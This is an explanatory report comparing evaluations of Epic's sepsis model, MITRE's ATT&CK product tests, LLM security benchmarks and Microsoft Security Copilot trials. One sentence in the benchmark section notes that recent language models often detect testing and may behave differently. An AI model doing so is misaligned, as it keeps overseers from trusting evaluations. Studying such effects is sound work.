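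Epic has a better case on definitions. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts. Dutta and colleagues cite a separate evaluation by Cull and colleagues, who also identified sepsis by billing codes and found an AUC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. Epic's figure was therefore reproducible when sepsis was defined by billing codes, but it did not measure whether the model could find sepsis before a hospital's doctors did.

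For version 2, Epic switched to Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis that requires a suspected infection and signs of failing organs. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, a spokesperson said Sepsis-3 did not exist when Epic developed the first model. That fits the training data, which end in 2015, but Sepsis-3 came out in 2016, two years before Epic released version 1.

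### Version 1 elsewhere, and the pooled review

Lyons and colleagues measured version 1 at nine hospitals in 2023 and found AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72, so Michigan's result was not an outlier. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

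*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston. Within six hours after an alert, the model had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6%. Over the whole hospital visit, sensitivity rose to about 42% and PPV to about 31%, but half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

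Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined the published tests of several Epic tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The sepsis model's pooled AUC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), and the whole interval lies below Epic's figures of 0.76 to 0.83. Epic's models for readmission and end-of-life care also did worse than the company had reported, while its model for general deterioration came close to the company's figure (0.79 against 0.80).

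The sepsis estimate of 0.65 is less well supported than its total of 922,754 patients suggests. It comes from three studies of version 1, two from Michigan and one by Lyons and colleagues that supplied nine of the eleven sites. The Michigan studies cover overlapping periods at the same hospital system, so the estimate probably counts some stays twice. Results also differ so much between sites that a hospital could not use 0.65 to predict its own result. The finding that results in outside tests were lower than Epic's figure is solid, because none of the eleven sites reached even 0.76.

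Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the studies mostly concerned its first-generation models. It said that the current sepsis model has built-in features for adapting it to each hospital, and that an independent study had validated it at four health systems. Epic is right that the sepsis studies mostly concerned version 1, but by its count more than 100 health care organisations were still using that version in August 2025, and the version 1 figures apply to their patients.

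### Version 2 at four health systems

The study Epic cited is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the critical 2021 study. Version 2 replaces the single formula with many small decision trees and adds up their results. Each of the four health systems had first tuned it on its own past patients' records. The researchers then collected live scores from 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits. For a fair comparison, they set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

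| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC per stay, before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per stay at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| AUC per prediction, next 12 hours | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
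| PPV per prediction, next 12 hours | 3% | 4% | 5% | 5% |

Epic had told the researchers that its own tests gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the AUCs at all four sites were close to that range or above it.

These AUCs shouldn't be compared directly with the 0.63 from 2021, because the patients differ. The earlier study covered people admitted to hospital, while the new one includes everyone seen in the emergency department, most of whom go home the same day. A model can easily give a low score to someone with a sprained ankle, which raises the AUC. In the data from Dutta and colleagues, the AUC for version 2 was 0.89 across all patients, but 0.75 among those admitted to hospital from the emergency department, who are the patients a ward nurse would look after.

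Wong and colleagues kept version 1 running in the background, which allowed a fair comparison of the two versions on the same patients. Version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. In another test, cited by Dutta and colleagues, Currey and Tarabichi found an AUC of 0.90 for version 2 and 0.77 for version 1 in a single emergency department. The improvement is real, but smaller than the rise from 0.63 to 0.92 suggests.

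The 60% sensitivity figure also omits some patients with sepsis. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the first hour of care unless a blood count result is available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count result. At Michigan, this removed 30% of all patients with sepsis. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all patients with sepsis.

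### Thresholds and local tuning

The threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold, while staff at Emory would have faced many more false alarms with Michigan's. A score of 60 also does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, so staff can't judge a patient's risk from the score alone.

Epic argued in 2021 that each hospital must find its own threshold. That is sound advice for version 2, but every threshold trades missed cases against false alerts. At a threshold of 9, Mass General Brigham, the Massachusetts hospital group that Dutta and colleagues studied, would have caught 82% of cases, with alerts on 21% of all visits and a PPV of 11%. For patients admitted from the emergency department, the best balance was at 18, which caught 69% of cases at a PPV of about 20%, but more than a third of those patients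 reached that threshold. Even at very high thresholds, which few patients reached, the PPV never rose above 50%.

Local tuning goes further than setting a threshold because it changes the weight the model gives each input. Mass General Brigham trained its copy on about 250,000 of its own past encounters. Epic presents tuning as the solution to differences between hospitals in their patients and record-keeping, which makes sense in principle. But the evidence is thin. All four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues used tuned models, and their results still ranged widely. None of the studies compared tuned and untuned copies on the same patients, so nobody has shown how much of version 2's improvement comes from tuning rather than from the better definition and the new type of model.

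### Leakage in version 2

Version 2 still uses data on medication and procedures, so leakage remained possible. Wong and colleagues tested for it by counting only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, instead of all those made before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. In the cases the model caught, its median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order. Version 1 had lost nearly all its accuracy under a similar test at Michigan.

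There are two reasons for caution. First, the alerts were live, so an alert may have led a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then helped classify the patient as septic. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, which counts against a large effect of this kind. Second, their definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so it left out patients with sepsis whom nobody ever treated. The study can therefore show that the model was ahead of clinicians who later acted, but not how well it detects sepsis in patients whom clinicians missed altogether, who are the patients Epic says the tool is for.

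Dutta and colleagues removed the first problem by running the model in silent mode on 198,494 visits, so that no alert could influence a doctor. The AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they counted only predictions made before a blood culture or antibiotic order, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate order. A separate measure that gives more weight to correct alerts improved at the same time, which suggests that the mix of patients had also changed, so the drop is hard to blame on leakage alone. Together, the two studies are good evidence that Epic greatly reduced the leakage, though some doubt remains about lactate.

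In the silent test, the model's AUC also depended on the definition of sepsis. With the same patients and scores, it was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the definition the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses for surveillance. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. Because there is no agreed ground truth, a hospital that quotes a single AUC for sepsis needs to say which definition it used.

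### The Tufts test: three AUCs from one set of patients

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method of counting can matter even more than the definition. The researchers ran version 2 in silent mode at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston, for eleven weeks in 2024. Of 31,951 stays, 1,049 (3.3%) involved sepsis. The model produced a new score every 15 minutes, and the researchers treated a score of 25 or more, Epic's recommended starting threshold, as an alert.

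They began with the usual method, which gives each stay a single score. For patients who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86. At the threshold of 25, the model caught 62% of the cases, about 650 patients, and wrongly flagged about 3,830 others, for a PPV of 14.5%.

Next they judged the predictions one at a time. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated an AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, giving more weight to the hours with more patients. The AUC was now 0.62 and the PPV about 4%.

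An imaginary patient shows where the difference comes from. Her score briefly reaches 30 at hour 20, rises again to 28 at hour 57, and sepsis begins at hour 60. The per-stay method uses only the scores from hours 52 to 60, so it counts the 28 as one success and leaves out the false alarm at hour 20. The per-prediction method counts that alarm as false, because no sepsis followed within eight hours. It also counts the low scores between hours 52 and 56 as misses. A researcher can choose the right eight hours only by already knowing when sepsis began, which a nurse on the ward doesn't know when the score appears.

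The unequal time windows also affect the per-stay AUC. A patient with sepsis could contribute the highest of up to 32 scores from eight hours, while the median patient without sepsis stayed only 4.7 hours, long enough for about 19 scores. The maximum tends to rise with the number of scores. If the scores were random, the highest of 32 would still exceed the highest of 19 about 63% of the time, giving an AUC of 0.63. The real effect is surely smaller, because a patient's successive scores resemble each other and most sepsis began within 12 hours of arrival, often leaving fewer than eight hours of scores.

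The same method can understate the model's performance in other groups of patients. In the Michigan data of Kamran and colleagues, patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis typically met the criteria after five. The patients without sepsis therefore had far more chances to reach a high score by chance, so the 0.62 for version 1 may be somewhat too low. This is another reason to distrust comparisons of per-stay AUCs between studies.

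The PPVs convert directly into a workload. The number of false alerts for each true one is:

false alerts per true alert = (1 − PPV) / PPV

The number of false positives per true positive is 0.855 divided by 0.145, or about 6, for the per-stay figure, and 0.96 divided by 0.04, or 24, for the per-prediction figure. The second PPV is lower mainly because far fewer patients develop sepsis in any given eight hours than at some point in their stay. The 24 false positives are hourly checks, not separate interruptions, since one spell of high scores can produce several false positives in a row.

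Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, so Tuttle and colleagues also tested the model with each alert muting further ones for eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm first, which then mutes the alert that would have come closer to the event. In the example above, a false alarm at hour 50 would have muted the correct one at hour 57.

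That last figure may be too pessimistic. If the calculation counts the silent hours after a correct alert as misses, it penalises the model for not repeating a warning the doctor has already received. It also leaves out any benefit from a false alarm that leads a nurse to watch the patient more closely. Wong and colleagues simulated the same eight-hour silence at their four systems and found that it substantially reduced the number of alerts, but the PPV stayed low. A hospital that mutes alerts this way should check which ones it loses.

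### Why Tufts found a lower figure per prediction

The per-prediction AUC of 0.62 at Tufts is well below the 0.75 to 0.85 at the four health systems, and below the 0.84 that Dutta and colleagues found with the same eight-hour horizon. Several differences could contribute:

- Tufts used Epic's general "global" model, while the other studies used locally tuned copies.
- Tufts identified organ failure by qSOFA, a quick bedside check of breathing, blood pressure and alertness. The four systems used the full SOFA score, which includes laboratory results.
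- Tufts calculated the AUC separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged, whereas the usual approach puts all predictions together.

The prediction horizon explains little of the gap, because the AUC at the four systems hardly changed between 4 and 12 hours. Tuning and the sepsis definition probably explain only part of it. They would also affect the per-stay AUC, and Tufts's per-stay AUC of 0.86 is in the middle of the range for the tuned models.

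That leaves hourly averaging as the most likely main cause. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, and scores were highest soon after arrival. When researchers pool all predictions, scoring a patient in hour 3 above another on day 3 can improve the model's measured performance. Hour-by-hour calculation removes that benefit because it compares only patients who have been in hospital for the same length of time. This is a harder test, and arguably closer to the task of a nurse deciding which of tonight's new arrivals to see first. Nobody has yet run both calculations on the same data, so the size of the effect is unknown.

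The figures differ much less for PPV, which determines the workload. Per prediction, PPV was about 4% at Tufts and 3% to 5% at the four systems over 12 hours. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff at the four systems would deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis. If each patient is counted once per stay, staff would need to assess only four to eight patients per case. The per-stay figure is the better guide to nurses' work if they put each flagged patient on a watchlist once and review the list at handover. If the software interrupts them whenever the score is high, their workload will be much closer to the per-prediction figure. None of these accuracy studies tested whether either arrangement saves lives.

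## MITRE's staged attacks: testing security tools by script

The ground truth is much clearer in a staged computer attack than in sepsis, where researchers could not agree on which patients had the condition. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs cybersecurity programmes, has held the best-known tests using staged attacks, the ATT&CK Evaluations, since 2019.

ATT&CK is MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as stealing passwords, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Most of the products in the tests are endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools, which monitor laptops and servers for signs of an attack and send alerts to a SOC. CrowdStrike (2025) and Sophos, two vendors in the 2025 round, describe their products as "AI-native".

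### How an evaluation works

Trifiletti, in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, describes how MITRE prepares an attack. Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, a research firm's commentary on the 2024 round, describes the days of testing. The procedure is roughly this:

1. MITRE picks a real group of attackers. Its analysts study public reports, malware samples and alerts, and write out the group's techniques in the order of a plausible attack. Vendors know in advance which threat MITRE will imitate.
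2. Engineers build the attacker's tools and a network for an imaginary victim. Other staff work through the traces that the attack leaves and decide what a product should be able to detect.
3. MITRE runs the attack against each product. It divides the attack into small actions called sub-steps, and for each one it records whether the product raised an alert and how much the alert explained.
4. The vendor gets a day to change the product, for example by adding detection rules, collecting more data or altering what appears on the screen. MITRE then retests it.
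5. MITRE tests protection last, by checking whether the product blocks an attack as well as noticing it.

In 2024 MITRE ran the protection tests as short sequences of a few techniques each. In one long attack, a product that blocked the first action would never be tested on the rest.

MITRE publishes the results for every product and does not name a winner. The vendors do that themselves.

### What background noise added in 2024

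A product can detect every attack by raising an alert about everything. Before 2024 the evaluations did little to discourage this, and Forrester reports that some vendors' products issued thousands of alerts in a single scenario. In the 2024 round MITRE mixed harmless activity into the attacks, counted the false positives, and published the number and severity of each product's alerts.

William Booth, who managed the evaluations, told CyberScoop that some products detected 100% of the attack but had a false-positive rate of 90%, according to MITRE's summary of the interview. If such a product gives only a yes or a no, its AUC is 0.55, barely better than guessing, although it would look perfect if judged only on detection.

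Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) counts the 2024 changes as a failure because some vendors responded by raising alerts on all of the noise. That seems too harsh, since vendors had also raised excessive alerts in earlier rounds, and the 2024 changes let buyers see this.

The 90% figure does not apply to an ordinary office, however. MITRE chose harmless actions that an attacker might also perform, such as running AppleScript, a tool for automating tasks on a Mac. Most of employees' work looks nothing like an attack, so a product's false-positive rate in an office should be far lower. But an office also produces far more harmless events, and the test results cannot be used to work out how many false alerts an analyst would get per shift.

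### The 2025 round and the vendors who left

For its 2025 staged attacks, MITRE imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks people into giving it access, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group. MITRE (2025) describes the Scattered Spider scenario as its first to include attacks on cloud systems.

In that scenario the attacker used stolen credentials to get past the victim's multi-factor login and into its Amazon cloud account. There the attacker created a privileged account, started a new server and copied files to storage outside the company. Administrators log in, create accounts and start servers every day, so a product has to use context to distinguish an intruder from an administrator. MITRE also attacked from devices without the vendor's software, and many products failed to detect that activity, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*.

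MITRE ran into the same ambiguity. In one of its seven protection tests, an attacker tampered with the trust settings between login systems. MITRE discarded the test for every vendor because legitimate administrative work was too hard to tell from the attack. Even though MITRE knew exactly what the attacker did, it could not say what a good product should have blocked.

Eleven vendors took part, down from 19 in 2024 and about 30 in 2023. Microsoft withdrew in June 2025, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks in September. All three said they wanted their engineers to work on products. CrowdStrike took part and advertised a perfect result. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) quotes Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, who said the tests had become "vendor theater", with vendors spending heavily on publicity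 rather than better security.

Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, accepted part of the blame. He said that the tests take a lot of a vendor's time, and that MITRE makes them harder each year and sometimes misjudges the balance. He also said MITRE had let a yearly forum with vendors lapse. Techzine made the opposite complaint, that the remaining vendors averaged almost 100%, so the test could hardly separate them.

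These two accounts are compatible if the vendors who expected to do badly stayed away, but that does not explain all the departures. When Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced its withdrawal, it noted that it had detected every technique in the previous two rounds without configuration changes. A vendor in that position can at best repeat its result, and even one miss would attract publicity. Whatever the motives, buyers comparing products in 2025 had no new MITRE results for three of the largest suppliers.

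### What changed in 2026

MITRE set up an advisory council in February 2026. In March, MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026) advertised a new round with "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results". The notice does not explain the second phrase, but it may well refer to the retest after a vendor's own changes. Field Effect (2026), a Canadian-founded security company, announced in May that it would take part. MITRE does not appear to have published results from the round by early December; in 2025 it published its results on 10 December.

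By then vendors had another option. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that SE Labs, a testing company in London, launched a programme called PIVOT in September. Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined. SE Labs follows each staged attack to its end, so buyers can see whether a product stopped the attack early or detected it but let it continue. Analysts at Gartner and Forrester will check the evidence before SE Labs publishes the results in January 2027.

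Palo Alto Networks returns to public testing with PIVOT, but neither Microsoft nor SentinelOne is among the participants named so far. With two programmes, vendors can also more easily choose the one that suits them.

### What Sophos's 100% means

Sophos announced "100% detection" in the 2025 round, with "zero misses" across 90 sub-steps. MITRE's ratings give more detail than that.

| MITRE's rating | What the alert tells an analyst | Sophos's sub-steps |
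|---|---|---|
| Technique | What the attacker did and by which method | 86 |
| Tactic | What the attacker was trying to achieve, but not the method | 1 |
| General | That something suspicious happened | 3 |
| None | Nothing, because there was no alert | 0 |

The results described so far support the claim, and 86 detailed alerts out of 90 is a strong result. However, the 100% comes from the "Configuration Change" run, according to a footnote to the announcement. Sophos's product had already been tested against the attack once, and the company had been able to adjust it before the retest. The announcement does not give Sophos's figure for the first run.

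The retest shows that the product collects the data needed to detect these actions and that Sophos's engineers can write rules for them quickly. The first run better indicates how the product would perform against an attacker nobody has prepared for, but even that result is optimistic because the vendor knew which groups to expect.

Sophos's announcement omits two results that readers should consider alongside the 100%. Forrester reports that Sophos generated hundreds of alerts in the detection scenarios, though many were of medium or low severity and the console may hide some of them. CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced only a handful, mostly by grouping related alerts into one case. Products from three vendors, Sophos, Cybereason and Cynet, also blocked harmless activity in a protection test that contained no attack.

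The 90 sub-steps are also a smaller sample than they seem, because they come from only two attacks, 62 from one and 28 from the other. Results within an attack are related: a product with good coverage of Amazon's cloud would detect many of the 62, and one without it would miss many. Even if the sub-steps were 90 independent attacks drawn at random, a perfect result would still be compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. The result is therefore good evidence of how Sophos's product handles those two attacks, but little evidence of how it would handle another.

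CrowdStrike made a stronger claim, reporting technique-level alerts for everything, no false positives and complete protection. But the chart in its announcement shows coverage "after all execution runs were completed", so the same doubt remains about the first attempt.

Forrester had warned buyers about such claims a year earlier. Its analysts pointed out that some ATT&CK techniques, such as opening a Unix command shell, are often harmless. A product that raised an alert whenever someone opened a shell would have perfect coverage of that technique, but a SOC full of Linux administrators would soon switch the rule off because of the false alarms.

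### Tuning, unrealistic settings and the missing analyst

The most common objection is that vendors tune their products for the test. Techzine calls the evaluations "a kind of open-book test", since vendors know the attacker in advance and can adjust their products during testing. Field Effect advertises that it entered without "scenario-specific adjustments", which suggests that such adjustments are common. Sophos's chief scientist, quoted by SE Labs, praised PIVOT for showing who really detects threats and who is "just tuning for test conditions".

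Tuning a product for the test can be legitimate. If a vendor learns about Scattered Spider's methods, writes good rules and ships them to every customer, the customers are better protected, which is what MITRE hopes for. Tuning is a problem when the rules match only MITRE's version of the attack, or when the vendor uses them in the test but never ships them to customers.

Techzine and Forrester both say that vendors turned on settings for the test that no customer would run. The alert counts that MITRE has published since 2024 partly address this problem, because the most aggressive settings usually produce the most alerts. A buyer can also ask the vendor for the exact settings it used and run them for a week on the buyer's own network.

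The absence of an analyst from these tests is harder to fix. MITRE credits a product with a detection when an alert appears, whether or not a person on shift would have opened it. In a SOC, the same alert might be hundreds deep in the queue or arrive ten minutes before handover. An analyst might also open it and wrongly close it as harmless. Microsoft included people in a scripted test, its timed experiment with Security Copilot, but MITRE scores only the product.

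Some of the artificial conditions work against the vendors. Many products learn over weeks what each employee normally does, but a test network has no real employees and no history. Forrester notes that the 2024 tests also left out the limits on user accounts that a real organisation would set. A product could therefore do worse in MITRE's tests than on a customer's network, though vendors reporting 100% have had little reason to complain publicly.

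### Why field records cannot replace the script

Knowing how often a product has caught real attacks would be of little use to a buyer, though these faults might make a buyer prefer to ask that. There are two reasons for this.

Serious attacks are rare. Suppose one product catches 95% of them and another catches 80%, a difference any SOC would care about. To show that difference reliably, a researcher would need about 75 serious attacks for each product (at 5% significance and 80% power). If an organisation suffers one a year, the researcher would need 75 comparable organisations using each product for a year. MITRE doesn't have to wait for real attacks or find comparable organisations, because it can run the same attack against 11 products.

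Records of attacks can also miss the most serious ones because nobody detected them. *Red teams* are testers who imitate attackers on an organisation's live network. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports on two such exercises by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. In both organisations, the red teams gained control of the domain, the system that manages accounts and computers, but only one SOC detected and contained the initial intrusion.

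If the intruders had been real, the other SOC's records would have shown a quiet period. A study based on those records would have counted no attacks and no misses, which would have made the product look good. Missing ground truth is also a problem with routine alerts. Staged attacks avoid it because the testers know about the attacks that nobody noticed.

This is a strong argument for scripted tests of detection, but not for scripted tests of how much time a product saves or whether analysts trust it, because daily use provides evidence on those questions. Nor does it favour MITRE's kind of script over others. CISA's exercises also used a known attack, but on a real network with its usual noise and its own staff. Such exercises are slow and expensive, and two organisations are too few to compare products. Still, for a large SOC choosing between two finalists, running its own small red-team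 exercise would probably be more informative than a slightly more precise published score.

### CyberSOCEval: multiple-choice questions for language models

MITRE tests whole products. Many newer SOC tools are built around a large language model, and researchers have written separate benchmarks to measure how much security work these models can do.

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a project by Meta and the security vendor CrowdStrike, sets models two kinds of task. In the first, the model answers 609 questions about logs of what malicious programs did when the researchers ran them in a sealed test computer. In the second, it answers 588 questions about 45 published reports on attackers. These questions require it to connect facts, for example to work out which industry a group's malware threatens.

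The questions are multiple choice, often with several right answers, and a model scores only if it picks all of them and nothing else. If the right options are A, C and F, a model that answers A and C gets zero. Random answers would score 0.63% on the malware questions and 1.7% on the report questions. The models got 23% to 34% of the malware questions right and 43% to 53% of the report questions. These scores can understate how useful a model is, since an answer with two of three correct options may still help an analyst.

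The results are also out of date. Deason and colleagues finished testing before they could include GPT-5 or Claude 4, so the results cover only models from mid-2025 or earlier. Reasoning at length before answering improved models' performance much less here than it does in mathematics and coding, and this may still be true of newer models. The researchers suspected that developers had not trained the reasoning models on security work.

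Meta's Llama models wrote most of the benchmark's questions, which may give Llama models an advantage in answering them, although security experts checked and edited every question. A Microsoft team later found a bug in the malware benchmark's code, and Deason and colleagues corrected the published results. An advantage of scripted tests is that outsiders can find such errors if the developer releases the code.

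Deason and colleagues wanted high scores to translate into real gains in efficiency, but did not test whether they do. They recommend using the benchmark to compare models and warn against using a score to predict accuracy in a working SOC. If one model scores 34% and another 23%, the first is probably the better candidate for a trial, but the scores don't measure how often either would be wrong at work.

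### ExCyTIn-Bench: investigating an attack in the logs

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) came closer to an analyst's job. Microsoft researchers and academic colleagues staged eight attacks on a fictional company, Alpine Ski House, and saved the activity in 57 tables of logs. The model starts with one alert and a question, such as which account an attacker used later, but isn't told how the tables are organised. It has at most 25 turns to find the answer by writing database queries, reading the results and deciding what to look up next.

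The researchers built the questions from a map of each attack that links alerts to the accounts, computers and addresses in them. They picked two alerts that were some distance apart and had a language model write a question leading from one to the other. The links in between supply the partial credit:

- A correct final answer scores 1.
- A wrong answer that contains the finding from the step just before the end scores 0.4.
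- Each step further back is worth 0.4 times as much as the one after it, so the next adds 0.16.

A model that got both of those intermediate findings but missed the end would score 0.56.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 0.293. Because the average includes partial credit, Claude Opus 4.5 fully answered at most 61% of the questions, and probably fewer. Both leading models date from late 2025, and the newest models would very likely do better, given the rate of improvement.

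Wu and colleagues also varied the logs, using GPT-4o:

| Logs available to the model | Logs from one attack only | Logs from all 44 days |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts and raw logs | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| Raw logs only | 0.213 | 0.184 |
| Alerts only | 0.459 | 0.382 |

The model did best (0.606) when it had only the alerts, because other software had already picked out the suspicious events and removed everything else. The test's design partly explains this result, since the researchers made the questions from the alerts. The model did worst (0.184) when it had to search 44 days of raw logs without any alerts, as an analyst must when hunting for an intruder that no detector has noticed. The lower score is more relevant to a SOC that hopes a language model will find what its other tools miss, although a newer model would raise both scores.

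Retries improved the scores a great deal. One version of GPT-4o scored 0.354 with a single attempt and 0.563 when it could make up to three and keep the best. But the software signaled when an attempt had failed, and an analyst investigating a live attack gets no such signal. Similarly, a customer can't see an attack once and reconfigure the product before the real one.

### The work these benchmarks leave out

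Every investigation in ExCyTIn-Bench concerns a real attack, so the model never has to decide whether one happened, a decision that takes up much of an analyst's shift. In Alahmadi and colleagues' study, most of the alarms participants described were harmless. A model that treats every alert as the start of an attack could therefore do well on this benchmark but waste analysts' time in a SOC.

The model in either benchmark also doesn't have to choose which of 50 open alerts to look at first, isolate a computer that a hospital may need, or write a note that the next shift can follow. Deason and colleagues hope to add a test of setting priorities, but expect the correct answer to be hard to define because it depends on what each organisation most needs to protect. Microsoft has since released CTI-REALM, a benchmark that tests AI agents on detection engineering, another part of the job, which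 has fairly clear right answers and involves turning knowledge about attackers into working detection rules.

Recent language models often detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently, so scripted tests are weaker evidence of how they perform in real work.

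## Microsoft Security Copilot: a paid experiment and live incident records

Security Copilot is Microsoft's assistant for security analysts, built on a large language model. It summarises incidents (groups of related alerts that an analyst handles as one case), explains malicious scripts, suggests responses and turns plain-English questions into database queries. Microsoft's tests of the tool included analysts, unlike CyberSOCEval and ExCyTIn-Bench. Microsoft has studied it in paid experiments and in customers' records, which is unusual for a security product. Microsoft employees carried out the main studies of both kinds.

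### Novices and professionals

*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes two rounds of the experiment. In October 2023 Microsoft tested 149 novices, paying them the going rate for basic IT skills. That winter it tested 147 professionals from a staffing agency that supplies security analysts to Microsoft and other large companies. Half of each group, chosen at random, got Copilot. Everyone worked in Defender XDR, Microsoft's console for investigating attacks.

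The subjects investigated two staged attacks, one with ransomware and one in which a fraudster had taken over a mailbox. They answered multiple-choice questions on what the attacker's scripts did, what had happened and how to respond. They also wrote a summary of the incident, and a language model checked it for 15 key facts that Microsoft's experts had chosen. The professionals' results were:

| Task | Score without Copilot | Score with Copilot | Time saved at equal accuracy |
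|---|---|---|---|
| Script analysis (of 5) | 3.54 | 3.97 | 10% (could be chance) |
| Incident report (of 5) | 3.15 | 3.13 | 21% |
| Response (of 5) | 2.95 | 2.97 | 26% slower |
| Summary (of 15 facts) | 4.67 | 6.95 | 46% |
| Overall (questions of 15) | 9.07 | 9.74 | 23% |

Microsoft's headline result is that professionals were 22% faster and 7% more accurate with Security Copilot. The accuracy gain was about two-thirds of a point on a 15-point test, and script analysis was the only question task on which accuracy clearly improved.

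The last column is partly a calculation. Many novices without Copilot gave up and guessed quickly, so a plain comparison of times would have made that group look better than it was. Edelman and colleagues therefore estimated how accuracy rose with time in the group without Copilot. They used that estimate to work out how long the group would have needed to match the Copilot group's accuracy, then compared the result with the Copilot group's actual time. This is reasonable, but it assumes that people who gave up would have improved at the estimated rate if they had kept going.

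Professionals took longer on the response task with Copilot. Edelman and colleagues point out that this was by far the shortest task and that Copilot often took 20 seconds or more to open. A single 20-second wait would account for the whole delay if the task normally took about 75 seconds. The explanation is plausible, and a faster product would remove the problem.

Novices gained more accuracy. Their overall score rose from 7.15 to 9.67, slightly above that of professionals without Copilot. Their summaries contained 10.6 of the key facts, up from 5.9 without the tool and far more than the professionals' summaries. The novices are unlikely to have understood the attacks better. Subjects could paste Copilot's summary into their answer, and perhaps more of the novices did so while professionals shortened it. The grader also had no instruction to look for unsupported claims, so three invented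 facts would not have lowered the score of a summary with ten correct ones.

Of the professionals who used Copilot, 97% agreed that they would want it the next time they did the task. The novices' answers are a reason not to treat this as a measure of performance. Novices who used Copilot estimated that it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the group without it took only 5 minutes longer. Some Copilot users may have been imagining how long equally good work would take unaided, but even so, how much people liked the tool was a poor guide to how much time it saved them.

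### What the laboratory setting left out

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their four tasks closely matched what Copilot can do. Real work seldom comes already divided into such tasks. The team showed that Copilot helps analysts find out what a given script does, but had less evidence on whether it helps them decide which script to examine.

The professionals also had none of their usual tools. An analyst who already has a good script decoder would gain less from Copilot's explanations than the experiment suggests, but professionals with more practice using Copilot might gain more.

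As in ExCyTIn-Bench, both cases were real attacks and the subjects did not have to set priorities. They also had no colleague to consult. They lost only a point for choosing the wrong response, a mistake that may shut down a hospital's server when an analyst makes it at work. The experiment is good evidence that Copilot can speed up some parts of an investigation, but those parts may take up only a fraction of a shift.

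Bono and Xu's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) describes a similar experiment that Microsoft ran with 181 IT administrators. Those with Copilot were about 35% more accurate and took 31% less time, again on tasks Microsoft had chosen.

### Incident records from 177 organisations

In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) compared 89 organisations that had adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not, using records of 95,522 real incidents. In the third month after adoption, Copilot was associated with a 30.13% shorter mean time to resolution (MTTR).

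The study measures the time from when an analyst opens an incident to when the analyst marks it resolved. This leaves out the time an incident waits in the queue, which may be most of the time an attacker has before anyone investigates. The study also includes only incidents that analysts closed within 12 hours, which excludes incidents that somebody forgot to close, but also long investigations into serious attacks.

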